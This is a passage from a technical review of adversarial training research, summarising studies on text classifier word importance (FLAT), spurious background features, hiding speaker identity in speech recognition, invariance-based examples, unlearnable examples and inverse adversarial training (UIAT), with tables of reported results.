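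A classifier can also become more robust without using more robust features. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network against small harmful changes to its parameters instead of its inputs. It raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but the change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.013. Accuracy rose because the network had fewer weaknesses unique to it.

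The measure assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn similar features. Crawford and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when results vary a lot between training runs, which could make the measure unreliable for small speech collections.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes a measure of whether classes share features. The measure multiplies each feature in a network's last layer by its weight for a class, averages the products over that class's attacked test images, and compares the averages for different classes. If the averages for two classes are very similar, the network uses many of the same features for both. These features are internal to the network, so relating them to something a person can name, such as a pause or a word, would require further analysis.

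### Whether the same words decide the answer

*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) compares the importance of words to a text classifier before and after an attack. In one example, a classifier correctly labels a film review as positive because of the word "clever". After an attack replaces some words, the classifier still labels the review correctly, but because of the neutral word "cinema". The same classifier then mislabels a negative review because of "cinema".

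They measured word importance mainly with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient of the output along a path from an empty input to the real text. They then ranked the words in the original and altered texts by importance and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the orders match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Their own method, FLAT, adds two things to adversarial training. It learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary, and it penalises differences between the score φ of a replaced word and that of its substitute:

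$$\text{loss}=L_{\text{labels}}+\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x'_i}\big|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x'_i)\big|$$

The first term is the loss on original and altered texts, plus a part that pushes most scores towards 0.5 so that only a few words stand out. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. In use, the classifier multiplies each word's embedding by the word's score. "Fantastic" and "marvelous" should therefore have a similar influence on the answer. As in A2T, training repeats the attacks, here in three to five rounds.

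The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, followed by Kendall's tau. SST2 contains short film reviews, and TREC contains questions sorted by topic.

| Training | SST2 | IMDB | AG News | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7% / 0.35 | 3.8% / 0.38 | 11.8% / 0.39 | 37.6% / 0.44 |
| Adversarial | 5.6% / 0.33 | 23.3% / 0.34 | 30.7% / 0.25 | 40.0% / 0.52 |
| FLAT | 12.4% / 0.44 | 28.4% / 0.46 | 32.3% / 0.45 | 55.0% / 0.58 |

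On AG News, adversarial training raised accuracy by 19 points but made the rankings less consistent. Chen and Ji tested four models (an LSTM, a CNN, BERT and DeBERTa) on four datasets with two attacks. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in all 32 combinations but lowered consistency in 12. FLAT did better than adversarial training on both measures in all 32, though its advantage in accuracy ranged from less than 0.1 to 38 points.

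FLAT also protected models better than adversarial training did against attacks not used in training. When trained with TextFooler examples from SST2, the CNN had 42.6% accuracy under PWWS with FLAT and 8.7% with adversarial training. The gains for BERT and DeBERTa were mostly much smaller. Under Clare, which uses a language model to rewrite parts of the text, DeBERTa's accuracy was 1.4% with FLAT and 1.1% with adversarial training.

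It is less clear that the consistency penalty causes the gains. In a test with the LSTM on SST2, accuracy under attack was 17.8% with the full method and 10.0% without the penalty. It was 8.2% with the penalty but without the part that makes some words stand out. In that case all the scores stayed close to 1, so the penalty had almost nothing to correct. Training with neither part should closely resemble adversarial training, but its accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 12.4% for adversarial training. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance or to details of the training.

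The consistency scores also have limits. Each model faced a new attack, and a more robust model may force the attacker to replace more words. The two texts then differ more, which could lower consistency even if the model's reasons for its answers are no worse. A classifier can also be consistent while relying on the wrong words, such as "cinema". The accuracies predate the rescaling test of Raina and colleagues, so overconfidence could have inflated some of them.

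### When training increases reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on spurious features, which tend to occur with a label but don't determine it. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) distinguish these from core features, which do determine the label. For example, the water behind a duck is a spurious feature because the correct label would still be "duck" if the bird were on land.

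They found that the effect depends on how the budget limits the attacker. Suppose that one core feature and three spurious ones always have the same value in the training data. A linear classifier could put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of 0.25 on each of the four. Both choices give the same score without an attack, but the most an attacker can subtract from it differs:

| What the budget ε limits | Core feature only | All four features |
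|---|---|---|
| The change to each feature | ε | ε |
| The total size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares) | ε | ε/2 |
| The sum of the absolute changes | ε | ε/4 |

If the attacker's budget limits the total change across all features, a classifier that uses more features forces the attacker to spread the change among them. Adversarial training then favours the spurious features, even though they add no information. If the budget limits each feature separately, the attacker can change all four by the full amount, so the classifier gains nothing from using more of them.

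In the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, adversarial training with a limit of ε on the change to each feature increased reliance on spurious features only when those features had a larger scale than the core ones. A feature with twice the range needs only half the weight to have the same effect on the score, so changing it by ε shifts the score half as much.

They then tested 20 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Ten were trained with a limit on the total change to each image, and ten with a limit on the change to each pixel. One test placed objects on new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. The drop was larger than after ordinary training for nine of the ten networks with a total limit, but for only five of the ten with a limit per pixel.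 In the worst case reported, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

A second test used pictures of land and water birds, and the background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new final layer on these pictures and left the rest of each network unchanged. They then compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap was larger than in normally trained networks for all ten networks adversarially trained with a limit on the total change to a picture, and for six of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. The evidence for this effect is therefore strong for the total limit and weak for the per-pixel limit.

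The adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their accuracy than ordinary ones on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. On blurred and noisy images, where the background still matches the object, both kinds of network lost about the same share, so lower accuracy in general does not seem to explain the results.

A spurious feature can make a classifier more robust. Moayeri and colleagues tinted images from five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and those from the other five slightly green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the higher the accuracy under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. So robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them, are not always relevant. Inverse adversarial examples can also lead a classifier to rely on backgrounds, as a later section explains.

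In speech, the background might be the sound of a room or a microphone. Mousavi and colleagues limited the total size of the noise, while Jati and colleagues limited the change to each sample. Based on the image results, Mousavi and colleagues' training would lead to more reliance on such cues. Testing this prediction would require recordings in which the room or microphone no longer matches the label.

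### Training a network to hide a feature

"Adversarial training" can also mean training two networks against each other without altering the inputs. The second network learns to predict a feature, such as the speaker's identity, from the first network's internal activations. The first network learns to do its own task while making that prediction inaccurate.

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, tried this with speech recognition. In their design, an encoder on the user's device turns speech into a list of numbers, the representation, and a remote server turns the representation into text. Ideally, the server would learn the words but not who spoke them. The training objective is

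$$\min_{\text{recogniser}}\;\max_{\text{speaker network}}\;\big(L_{\text{words}}-\alpha\,L_{\text{speaker}}\big)$$

The speaker network is trained to lower its loss by recognising voices better, while the recogniser, which includes the encoder, is trained to raise that loss. A single training update does both, because a layer reverses the sign of the speaker network's gradient before it reaches the encoder. α sets the weight given to hiding the speaker relative to transcribing the words.

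The table shows how identifiable speakers still were. For known speakers, a network matched each recording to one of the 251 people used in training. For unseen speakers, a separate system tested whether two recordings came from the same person, so a higher error rate means better privacy.

| Representation | Known speakers, accuracy | Unseen speakers, equal error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
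| Ordinary sound features | 93.1% | 5.72% | – |
| Recogniser, no hiding | 46.3% | 23.07% | 10.9% |
| Recogniser, α = 0.5 | 6.4% | 21.97% | 12.5% |
| Recogniser, α = 2 | 2.5% | 19.56% | 12.5% |

The method appears to work almost perfectly for known speakers. But unseen speakers became slightly easier to recognise, and most of the real gain in privacy came from ordinary training for speech recognition. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the speaker network may have been too simple, may have seen too few speakers, or may have been trained on a task too different from comparing two unfamiliar voices.

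The two tests also used different systems. The known-speaker test used the network design that the encoder was trained to defeat. The system for unseen speakers had a different design and was trained on more than ten times as many recordings, though many were copies with added noise or echo. It may have been better at detecting the remaining information about the speaker's identity. Testing a new system of this kind on the known speakers would distinguish between the two explanations. Similarly, a defence may withstand only the attack used in training.

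Even a successful test of this kind does not measure whether the recogniser relies on a feature, because a representation can contain the speaker's identity without the recogniser's output depending on it. To measure reliance, a tester has to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

### Ignoring changes that alter the label

A classifier can also become too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the correct label changes but the classifier's answer doesn't. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust classifiers still labelled it as a 3.

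Adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore a real difference when the attacker's budget is larger than the smallest change that alters the correct label. In the class-average example, suppose the sign of the feature defines the label. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can turn +1 into −0.2, which changes the correct label, but adversarial training keeps the old one.

A smaller budget avoids this error but may leave the classifier vulnerable to larger changes that preserve the label. No single budget avoids both problems if some harmless changes are larger than some meaningful ones, as is common in images. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance without this flaw is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because with such a measure one could label any input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

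The researchers made some of these examples automatically. They found the most similar training image of another digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within the limit on pixel changes. They made others by hand. People then labelled the changed images, and a change counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

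One classifier had a mathematical guarantee that its answer would stay correct for 87% of test images under any change of this size. The guarantee assumes that such changes never alter the correct label. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the new automatic examples and 12% of the new handmade ones. The guarantee held, but the guaranteed answer was wrong whenever the digit itself had changed. Other classifiers trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 were also more prone to this error than undefended ones.

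#### Training against both errors

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to correct both errors on handwritten digits. They used PGD with a budget of 0.3 to generate the usual adversarial examples, along with 500 automatically generated invariance-based images that ten people relabelled. For the tests under attack, they used 100 images of each kind, including handmade invariance-based examples from Tramèr and colleagues.

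| Training | No attack | PGD | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

PGD training made the classifier much worse at detecting real changes. Training on both kinds of example at once recovered much of this loss and kept most of the protection against PGD, whereas training on one kind and then the other partly undid the effect of the first. With only 100 test images, each figure could easily be off by several points, but the overall pattern is clear.

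The labels mattered even more. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary classifier on these examples with the original images' labels, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% when they used human labels. Generating the examples automatically is therefore not enough, because people still have to decide which changes altered the digit.

The same error can occur in text. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls a classifier fickle if its answer changes when the meaning does not, and obstinate if its answer stays the same when the meaning changes. The method trains the classifier to avoid both. A2T-MLM could encourage obstinacy when its replacements reverse the meaning, because the classifier then learns to ignore words that should decide the answer. This would appear as greater robustness if an attack only checks whether the answer stays the same. To detect the error,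 a test also needs edits that reverse the correct label, like those that annotators wrote in the fourth round of the German hate speech study.

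## What a model learns from examples made easier to classify

Reversed adversarial training can make a classifier depend more on features that an attacker can reverse, because its examples exaggerate whatever features the classifier already uses.

### The best-case margin

Take the linear classifier from the first section, with weights (1, 0.5), and the input (1, 1) with label +1. A reversed search with a budget of 0.4 raises both features to 1.4. The margin rises from 1.5 to 2.1 and the loss falls from 0.201 to 0.116. In general, the search adds exactly what an attacker would subtract:

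$$\text{best-case margin} = y\,(w\cdot x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Training on examples made easier to classify lowers the loss by raising the model's margin on those examples. Larger absolute weights raise this margin, even on features unrelated to the label. Such weights do not make the model more accurate on unaltered inputs, but they let an attacker do more damage.

The effect is clearest for a weak feature, such as the second feature in the earlier case, which was 0.2. The table shows how much one update changes each weight, as a multiple of the learning rate.

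| Version used in training | Input | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.2) | +0.250 | +0.050 |
| Adversarial | (0.6, −0.2) | +0.227 | −0.076 |
| Reversed | (1.4, 0.6) | +0.216 | +0.093 |

The reversed version almost doubles the boost to the weak feature and slightly reduces the boost to the strong one.

The search also reinforces mistakes. If a useful feature has a negative weight by chance, the search moves the feature away from its correct label, because that raises the margin. With a large enough budget, the altered data then support the wrong sign for that weight.

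### Changes computed once and stored

A developer can search for new changes at every update or, as Zhu and colleagues appear to have done, compute the changes once and store them. Stored changes stay the same during training, so the classifier can learn them like any other property of the data. If the weights have the right signs, the changes move every feature towards the example's label. A feature that averaged η for one class and −η for the other now averages η + ε and −(η + ε), which makes it a stronger cue.

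In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) analyse examples made easier to classify, using data with one strong feature, which averages 1 or −1, and many weak ones. They triple the averages of the weak features and leave the strong one unchanged. They prove that the best classifier for the altered data is less accurate on the original data than the best classifier for the original data.

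The table shows an example with 10,000 weak features that average 0.01. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can change each one by 0.02.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Best for the original data | 92.1% | 49.4% |
| Best for the altered data | 89.7% | 26.1% |

Replacing the original training examples with easier versions lowers accuracy by only 2.4 points on clean inputs but by 23 points under attack, so someone who tests only on clean inputs could easily miss the change.

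This argument relies on the classifier being linear, so that a feature changes in the same direction for every input in a class and the changes add up to a consistent cue. A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, so the changes may have little in common. The calculation also assumes that training finds the best possible classifier, but a network that is already confident learns very little from an easier example. The linear model is therefore evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

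### Images that networks fail to learn from

The most extreme results come from research on protecting personal photographs. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people publish pictures that look normal but are useless for training a classifier. They took the min-max problem of adversarial training and replaced the inner maximum with a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

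Both parts now lower the same loss. For CIFAR-10, the method works as follows:

1. Train a network for ten updates on the altered images.
2. Hold the network still and run 20 steps of PGD in reverse on every training image, changing each pixel by at most 8/255.
3. Repeat both steps until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered images.
4. Publish the altered images with their correct labels.

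The network gets only a few updates at a time. With more, it would probably learn the content of the images and reach a low loss without the noise, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce.

Huang and colleagues then trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, fell from 94.8% to 19.9%. In a second version, all images of a class received the same noise pattern, and accuracy fell to 16.4%. Guessing would give 10%. The noise also lowered the accuracy of three other network designs.

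When all the images in a class share one noise pattern, the network can identify the class from the pattern alone, but the test images don't contain it. If each image has its own noise instead, there is no obvious pattern to learn. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network ignores these images because their loss is already close to zero.

Noise generated separately for each example can also reveal the label. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) trained one network to generate noise for each training image and another to classify the altered images. Given only the noise, the classifiers still predicted the correct label 73% to 95% of the time, depending on the image collection. On CIFAR-10, training on the altered images lowered test accuracy from 77.3% to 28.8%. This shows that a network can learn the alteration instead of the content, but it does not test reversed training,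 because Feng and colleagues chose the noise to cause errors on unaltered images, not to lower the training loss.

Changes that raise the loss can also become cues. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial noise made separately for each image did not stop a network from learning. But in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) measured only 8.6% accuracy after ordinary training on another group's adversarial images, compared with 22.7% on Huang and colleagues' images. Tao, Feng and colleagues' own loss-lowering changes reduced accuracy only from 94.2% to 75.9%. They computed these changes on a network they had already trained, which is closer to reversed training than the alternating method above. The damage therefore seems to depend on how consistently the stored changes reveal the label, as well as on whether they raise or lower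 the loss.

### Loss-lowering noise in speech

*SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to voice cloning. It adds noise to a person's recordings so that a speech synthesiser trained on them cannot imitate the voice well. One term in its main method lowers the loss by reducing the difference between the synthesiser's output and the recording, but a second term pushes the output towards random noise.

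Patch-To-All, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, does use noise designed only to lower the loss. It computes the noise on a short fragment and applies it to the whole recording. The table gives results for one synthesiser. The word error rate measures how often a speech recogniser got words wrong in the cloned speech, and Zhang and colleagues count a similarity above 0.25 as a successful clone.

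| Noise added to the training recordings | Word error rate | Similarity to the real voice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 0.60 |
| Random | 27.7% | 0.47 |
| Loss-lowering (Patch-To-All) | 59.0% | 0.29 |
| Loss-raising | 57.7% | 0.32 |
| Main *SafeSpeech* method | 99.6% | 0.20 |

Loss-lowering noise did about as much harm as loss-raising noise, and far more than random noise. With another synthesiser, StyleTTS2, loss-lowering noise raised the word error rate only from 23.5% to 26.8%. These results are weak evidence about speech classifiers, because a synthesiser learns to reproduce a recording, including any noise in it, while a classifier only has to find something in the recording that predicts the label.

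### Why adversarial training partly undoes the effect

If someone has changed an image x into x′ by at most ε, the original is also within ε of the altered version. A search around x′ with the same budget could therefore find x, so the worst loss it can find is at least as high as the loss on x:

$$L(\theta,x,y)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x'+\delta,\,y)$$

Adversarial training lowers the right-hand side, which also limits the loss on the original images. Tao and colleagues (2021) use this argument to recommend adversarial training when a developer suspects that someone has altered the training data.

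*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training with different budgets on CIFAR-10 images altered with Huang and colleagues' method. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Budget in adversarial training | Trained on original images | Trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.7% | 13.2% |
| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% |
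| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% |

The noise had a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training with half that budget, well below the size that the inequality requires, removed most of the noise's effect. Accuracy at 4/255 was still six points below that of ordinary training on the originals, but adversarial training usually lowers accuracy by five points.

Adversarial training recovers less accuracy when the noise is larger. When Huang and colleagues increased their noise to 24/255 and kept the adversarial training budget at 8/255, accuracy reached 79%, compared with about 85% for the smaller noise. Fu and colleagues designed noise that keeps the loss low even after an adversarial search. Against this noise, adversarial training at 4/255 reached only 48.2% accuracy.

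#### Accuracy can recover without robustness

Training on examples made easier to classify can leave a model less robust even when its clean accuracy improves. Tao and colleagues (2022) applied their loss-lowering changes to every training image and then used adversarial training, both with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, but accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 50.6% to 37.6%.

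In the linear model, the stored change raises a weak feature's average from η to η + ε, and the search during training lowers it by ε, back to η. Adversarial training therefore produces the same accurate but easily attacked classifier as ordinary training on the original data. The training budget has to reach ε + η to make the classifier drop the weak features. A budget of 2ε is enough for any kind of data, since every point within ε of an original example is within 2ε of the altered example.

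With a larger training budget of 14/255, accuracy under the same attack recovered to 52.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.0%.

Not all loss-lowering noise has this effect. Adversarial training on Huang and colleagues' images gave 50.7% robust accuracy, about the same as training on the original images. Tao and colleagues found that computing their changes on a slightly robust network made the changes more harmful, probably because the changes then strengthen features that a small attack cannot remove.

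### What happens when the originals remain

An important difference is that an unlearnable dataset replaces the original images, whereas Zhu and colleagues added their altered transcripts to the originals. Huang and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 training images they altered, and compared training on all the images with training on only the unaltered ones. The table gives results for noise made separately for each image.

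| Share altered | Whole mixture | Unaltered part only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

Accuracy collapses only when every training image is altered. If some are left unaltered, adding the altered images improves accuracy slightly, though by less than the same number of unaltered images would. The collapse can also be limited to one class. When Huang and colleagues altered only the bird images, the network failed to recognise most birds but still recognised the other classes.

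A network can learn from the unaltered images and also learn the cue. To test this, Huang and colleagues added the noise pattern of a different class to unaltered test images. The network chose the pattern's class more than 75% of the time only when at least 80% of the training images carried loss-lowering patterns, compared with 20% for adversarial patterns. A loss-lowering cue therefore seems relatively weak when half of the training data are unaltered.

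The 2022 experiments by Tao and colleagues support the same conclusion. Adversarial training gave 47.0% robust accuracy when 40% of the images were unaltered, 49.2% when 60% were, and 50.6% when all were. Clean accuracy was three to four points higher with the two mixtures than with the fully unaltered set. A mixture of half originals and half easier examples might therefore lose only a few points of robust accuracy.

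In all these mixtures, each image appears in only one version. Reversed training that keeps the originals includes both versions of every input, so every cue in an altered copy is missing or weaker in its original. Having to classify both versions should prevent a collapse, but it doesn't stop the classifier from relying more on the cue.

#### A calculation with pauses

In the earlier example, patients make six long pauses on average and healthy speakers make three, and the odds that someone with six pauses has dementia are about 3.2 to 1. Suppose that reversed edits raise the patients' average to eight and lower the healthy speakers' to one, and that the counts still follow a Poisson distribution. The table compares classifiers that fit each set of training data perfectly.

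| Training data | Odds of dementia at six pauses | Accuracy on real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3.2 to 1 | 76.5% |
| Originals and altered versions | 5.6 to 1 | 74.8% |
| Altered versions only | 239 to 1 | 74.8% |

Suppose the speaker's words, taken separately, favour health by 10 to 1. The first two classifiers would correctly give more weight to the words, but the third would diagnose dementia from the pauses. Keeping the original examples prevents most of the exaggeration because they include many healthy people who make several long pauses. The odds still rise by about three quarters.

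The example shows why accuracy is a poor way to tell whether a classifier has come to rely more on a cue. Both classifiers trained on altered versions lose 1.7 points of accuracy, although one relies on pauses far more than the other. The classifier that Zhu and colleagues tested could therefore have come to rely more on pauses after reversed training, even though its accuracy fell only slightly.

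### When easier examples can help

Changing training examples to lower the model's loss can be useful if a developer does it selectively. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (Zhou, Yang and Wu, 2023) studies three situations: wrong labels in the training data, a class with few examples, and a class that is harder to recognise than the other.

Wrong labels are the simplest case. Suppose the input (1, 1) should have the label +1, but the training data give it −1. In units of the learning rate, one update on this input lowers each weight of the linear classifier above by 0.818. The adversarial version of the input lowers each weight by 1.247, because it exaggerates the mismatch between the input and its label. The reversed version lowers each weight by 0.427, about half as much as the original, so the wrong label does less harm.

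When one class is easier or larger than the other, Zhou and colleagues make its examples easier to classify and the other class's examples harder. Suppose the two classes are centred on −2 and 2. Moving the first centre to −2.2 and the second to 1.8 shifts the midpoint from 0 to −0.2. The boundary moves with it, so the classifier makes fewer mistakes on the second class and more on the first. Adversarial training with equal budgets would move the centres to −1.8 and 1.8 and leave the midpoint at 0.

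A developer may not know which labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues train a small network to select a treatment for each example, based on signals such as the example's loss and margin. They report that their method outperforms existing forms of adversarial training. The benefit comes from treating some examples differently from others, so their results do not support making every example easier, as reversed adversarial training does.

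### How to test for a stronger cue

An experiment on pauses could measure the effect directly. It would need far more people than the 71 in the dementia test, and several copies of the classifier trained on each of these sets:

- the original transcripts, with each one included twice;
- the originals and copies with random pause edits;
- the originals and copies with loss-lowering pause edits;
- only the copies with loss-lowering edits.

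The first two sets are controls. They show whether any difference comes from training on more examples or from editing pauses in general. The second should use the same number of edits per transcript as the third.

The tester would then apply the same edits to every classifier's test transcripts, such as one long pause added to each transcript at a position chosen in advance, and measure how much the edit raises the score for dementia. Searching for new edits for each classifier would be a useful second test, but the comparison would be less direct because the edits would differ. Because reversed training may also make a classifier overconfident in general, the tester should first rescale the scores on unaltered validation transcripts, as Raina and colleagues do.

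If reversed training strengthens the cue, the third group of classifiers should react more to the added pause than the first two, and the fourth should react most. Replacing every word with the same placeholder would be a further check, similar to giving an image classifier only the noise. A classifier that relies more on pauses should then keep more of its accuracy. Repeating the experiment with a new search before each pass through the training data would show whether storing the changes strengthens the effect.

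## Inverse adversarial examples as training targets and as a correction at test time

Inverse adversarial examples have given their best results in a method that trains the network on adversarial examples and uses the inverse ones only to supply the predictions it should aim for. Other researchers make similar changes to inputs after training, to correct or check each one before the classifier labels it.

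### Why the original image can be a poor target

Many forms of adversarial training ask a network to make similar predictions for an image and its adversarial version. A widely used one, TRADES, minimises

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\omega\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels, and L is the usual loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. ω is the weight of the KL term.

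This works well if the network classifies the original correctly. If it misclassifies a cat as a dog, the second term trains it to favour "dog" on the adversarial version too. Dong and colleagues split test images into an easier and a harder half by how well a network classified them without an attack. In an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell more on the harder half as the attack grew stronger.

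Their method, universal inverse adversarial training (UIAT), therefore takes its target from an inverse adversarial example:

$$-\log q_y+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

The network predicts probabilities q for the adversarial example and p for the inverse example, and q_y is the probability in q for the correct label. On CIFAR-10, λ is 3.5.

If p stays fixed, this loss is lowest when q is a weighted average of the correct label and the target:

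$$q=\frac{e_y+\lambda p}{1+\lambda}$$

where e_y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Suppose that the network gives a picture of a cat a 30% probability of being a cat and 60% of being a dog, and that the inverse version reverses these two figures. The table shows what the loss then asks for on the adversarial example.

| Source of the target | Target: cat / dog | Best prediction: cat / dog |
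|---|---|---|
| Original image | 30% / 60% | 46% / 47% |
| Inverse adversarial example | 60% / 30% | 69% / 23% |

With the original as the target, even a network that fits the loss perfectly still calls the cat a dog.

The formula also shows why the inverse example shouldn't be too easy. If the network is certain of the example's correct label, the target equals the label, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training with a larger loss.

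### How UIAT makes its targets

Finding a separate inverse change for every image takes almost as long as finding the adversarial one. Dong and colleagues instead keep one change for each class, which they add to all its images. For class c, they look for the change z that most reduces the average loss on the class's N images in the current batch:

$$\min_{\lVert z_c\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon'}\;\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}L_{\text{inv}}(x_i+z_c,\,y_i)$$

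The budget ε′ is 4/255 per pixel, half the budget for the adversarial examples. L_inv is the usual loss plus a term that keeps the network's internal features close to those of the original image and away from those of the adversarial one. Dong and colleagues added this term partly to prevent extremely confident predictions.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Run ten steps of PGD to find an adversarial version of each image.
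2. Add the current change for its class to each original image.
3. Improve each class's change by a single gradient step.
4. Use the network's predictions for the inverse images as targets, and update the network on the adversarial images.

Sharing the changes reduced the training time for a small network from 2.83 to 2.20 minutes per pass through the data. TRADES took 2.57 minutes and ordinary training took 0.35.

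Unlike training on the unlearnable images, this training is unlikely to make the network learn these class-wide patterns instead of the objects, because no part of the loss measures whether it labels the inverse images correctly.

The predictions also fluctuate during training. From the 75th of 100 passes, UIAT averages them with those from earlier passes:

$$p^{(t)}=0.9\,p^{(t-1)}+0.1\,f(\check{x})$$

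where x̌ is the inverse example. The latest prediction has a weight of only 10%, and the last seven passes together have about half the weight.

### What UIAT gained

Dong and colleagues compared UIAT with four kinds of adversarial training on a small network, ResNet-18. Of these, MART gives more weight to misclassified images, and HAT tries to avoid unnecessarily wide margins. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, with a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

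| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.80 / 47.68 | 57.39 / 23.18 | 92.46 / 46.07 |
| TRADES | 82.45 / 48.88 | 54.36 / 23.14 | 90.63 / 52.62 |
| MART | 82.20 / 48.04 | 54.78 / 24.58 | 89.88 / 48.44 |
| HAT | 84.86 / 48.85 | 58.73 / 23.34 | 92.06 / 52.06 |
| UIAT | 85.01 / 49.11 | 59.55 / 25.73 | 93.28 / 52.45 |

UIAT has the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets. Its robust accuracy is clearly higher only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.23 points ahead of TRADES, and on SVHN it is 0.17 points behind. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 49% is half a point, so the CIFAR-10 difference could easily be due to chance.

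UIAT looks better when tested against a weaker attack. It led TRADES by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 20 steps, ten times its lead under the stronger AutoAttack.

Still, higher clean accuracy with no loss of robustness is a gain, since adversarial training usually improves one by reducing the other. UIAT also did well when Dong and colleagues trained and tested with larger budgets. At 16/255, its robust accuracy was 21.82%, compared with 18.70% for TRADES, and their clean accuracy was similar. But when both networks were trained at 8/255 and then attacked with larger changes, TRADES was more robust.

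UIAT can also improve the faster kinds of adversarial training that use a single gradient step. It raised the robust accuracy of one of them, N-FGSM, from 48.24% to 49.84%, and its clean accuracy by a similar amount. But it couldn't fix training that had already failed. RS-FGSM, another single-step method, had 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 10/255 with or without UIAT.

#### How much comes from the inverse examples

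Dong and colleagues also tested parts of the method on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| A separate inverse change for each image | 83.97% | 48.33% |
| One change per class | 85.19% | 47.63% |
| One change per class, with the feature term | 85.11% | 48.47% |
| One change per class, with averaging | 84.85% | 48.83% |
| Full method | 85.01% | 49.11% |

The simplest version, in the first row, is slightly less robust than TRADES. Sharing the changes raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness somewhat, and averaging recovers more of that robustness than the feature term does. Averaging could help with any target, so a useful control would average the predictions for the original images in the same way. Without that control, the full method's result can't be attributed entirely to the inverse examples.

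A faster version of UIAT raises the same question. It uses the original images as targets for most of the training, computes inverse examples only in the 80th pass, and keeps its predictions on them as fixed targets for the remaining 20 passes. It reached 84.98% clean and 49.05% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the full method. Perhaps the network mainly needs steady, more accurate targets late in training, and inverse examples are one way to provide them.

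### Confidence that comes from the background

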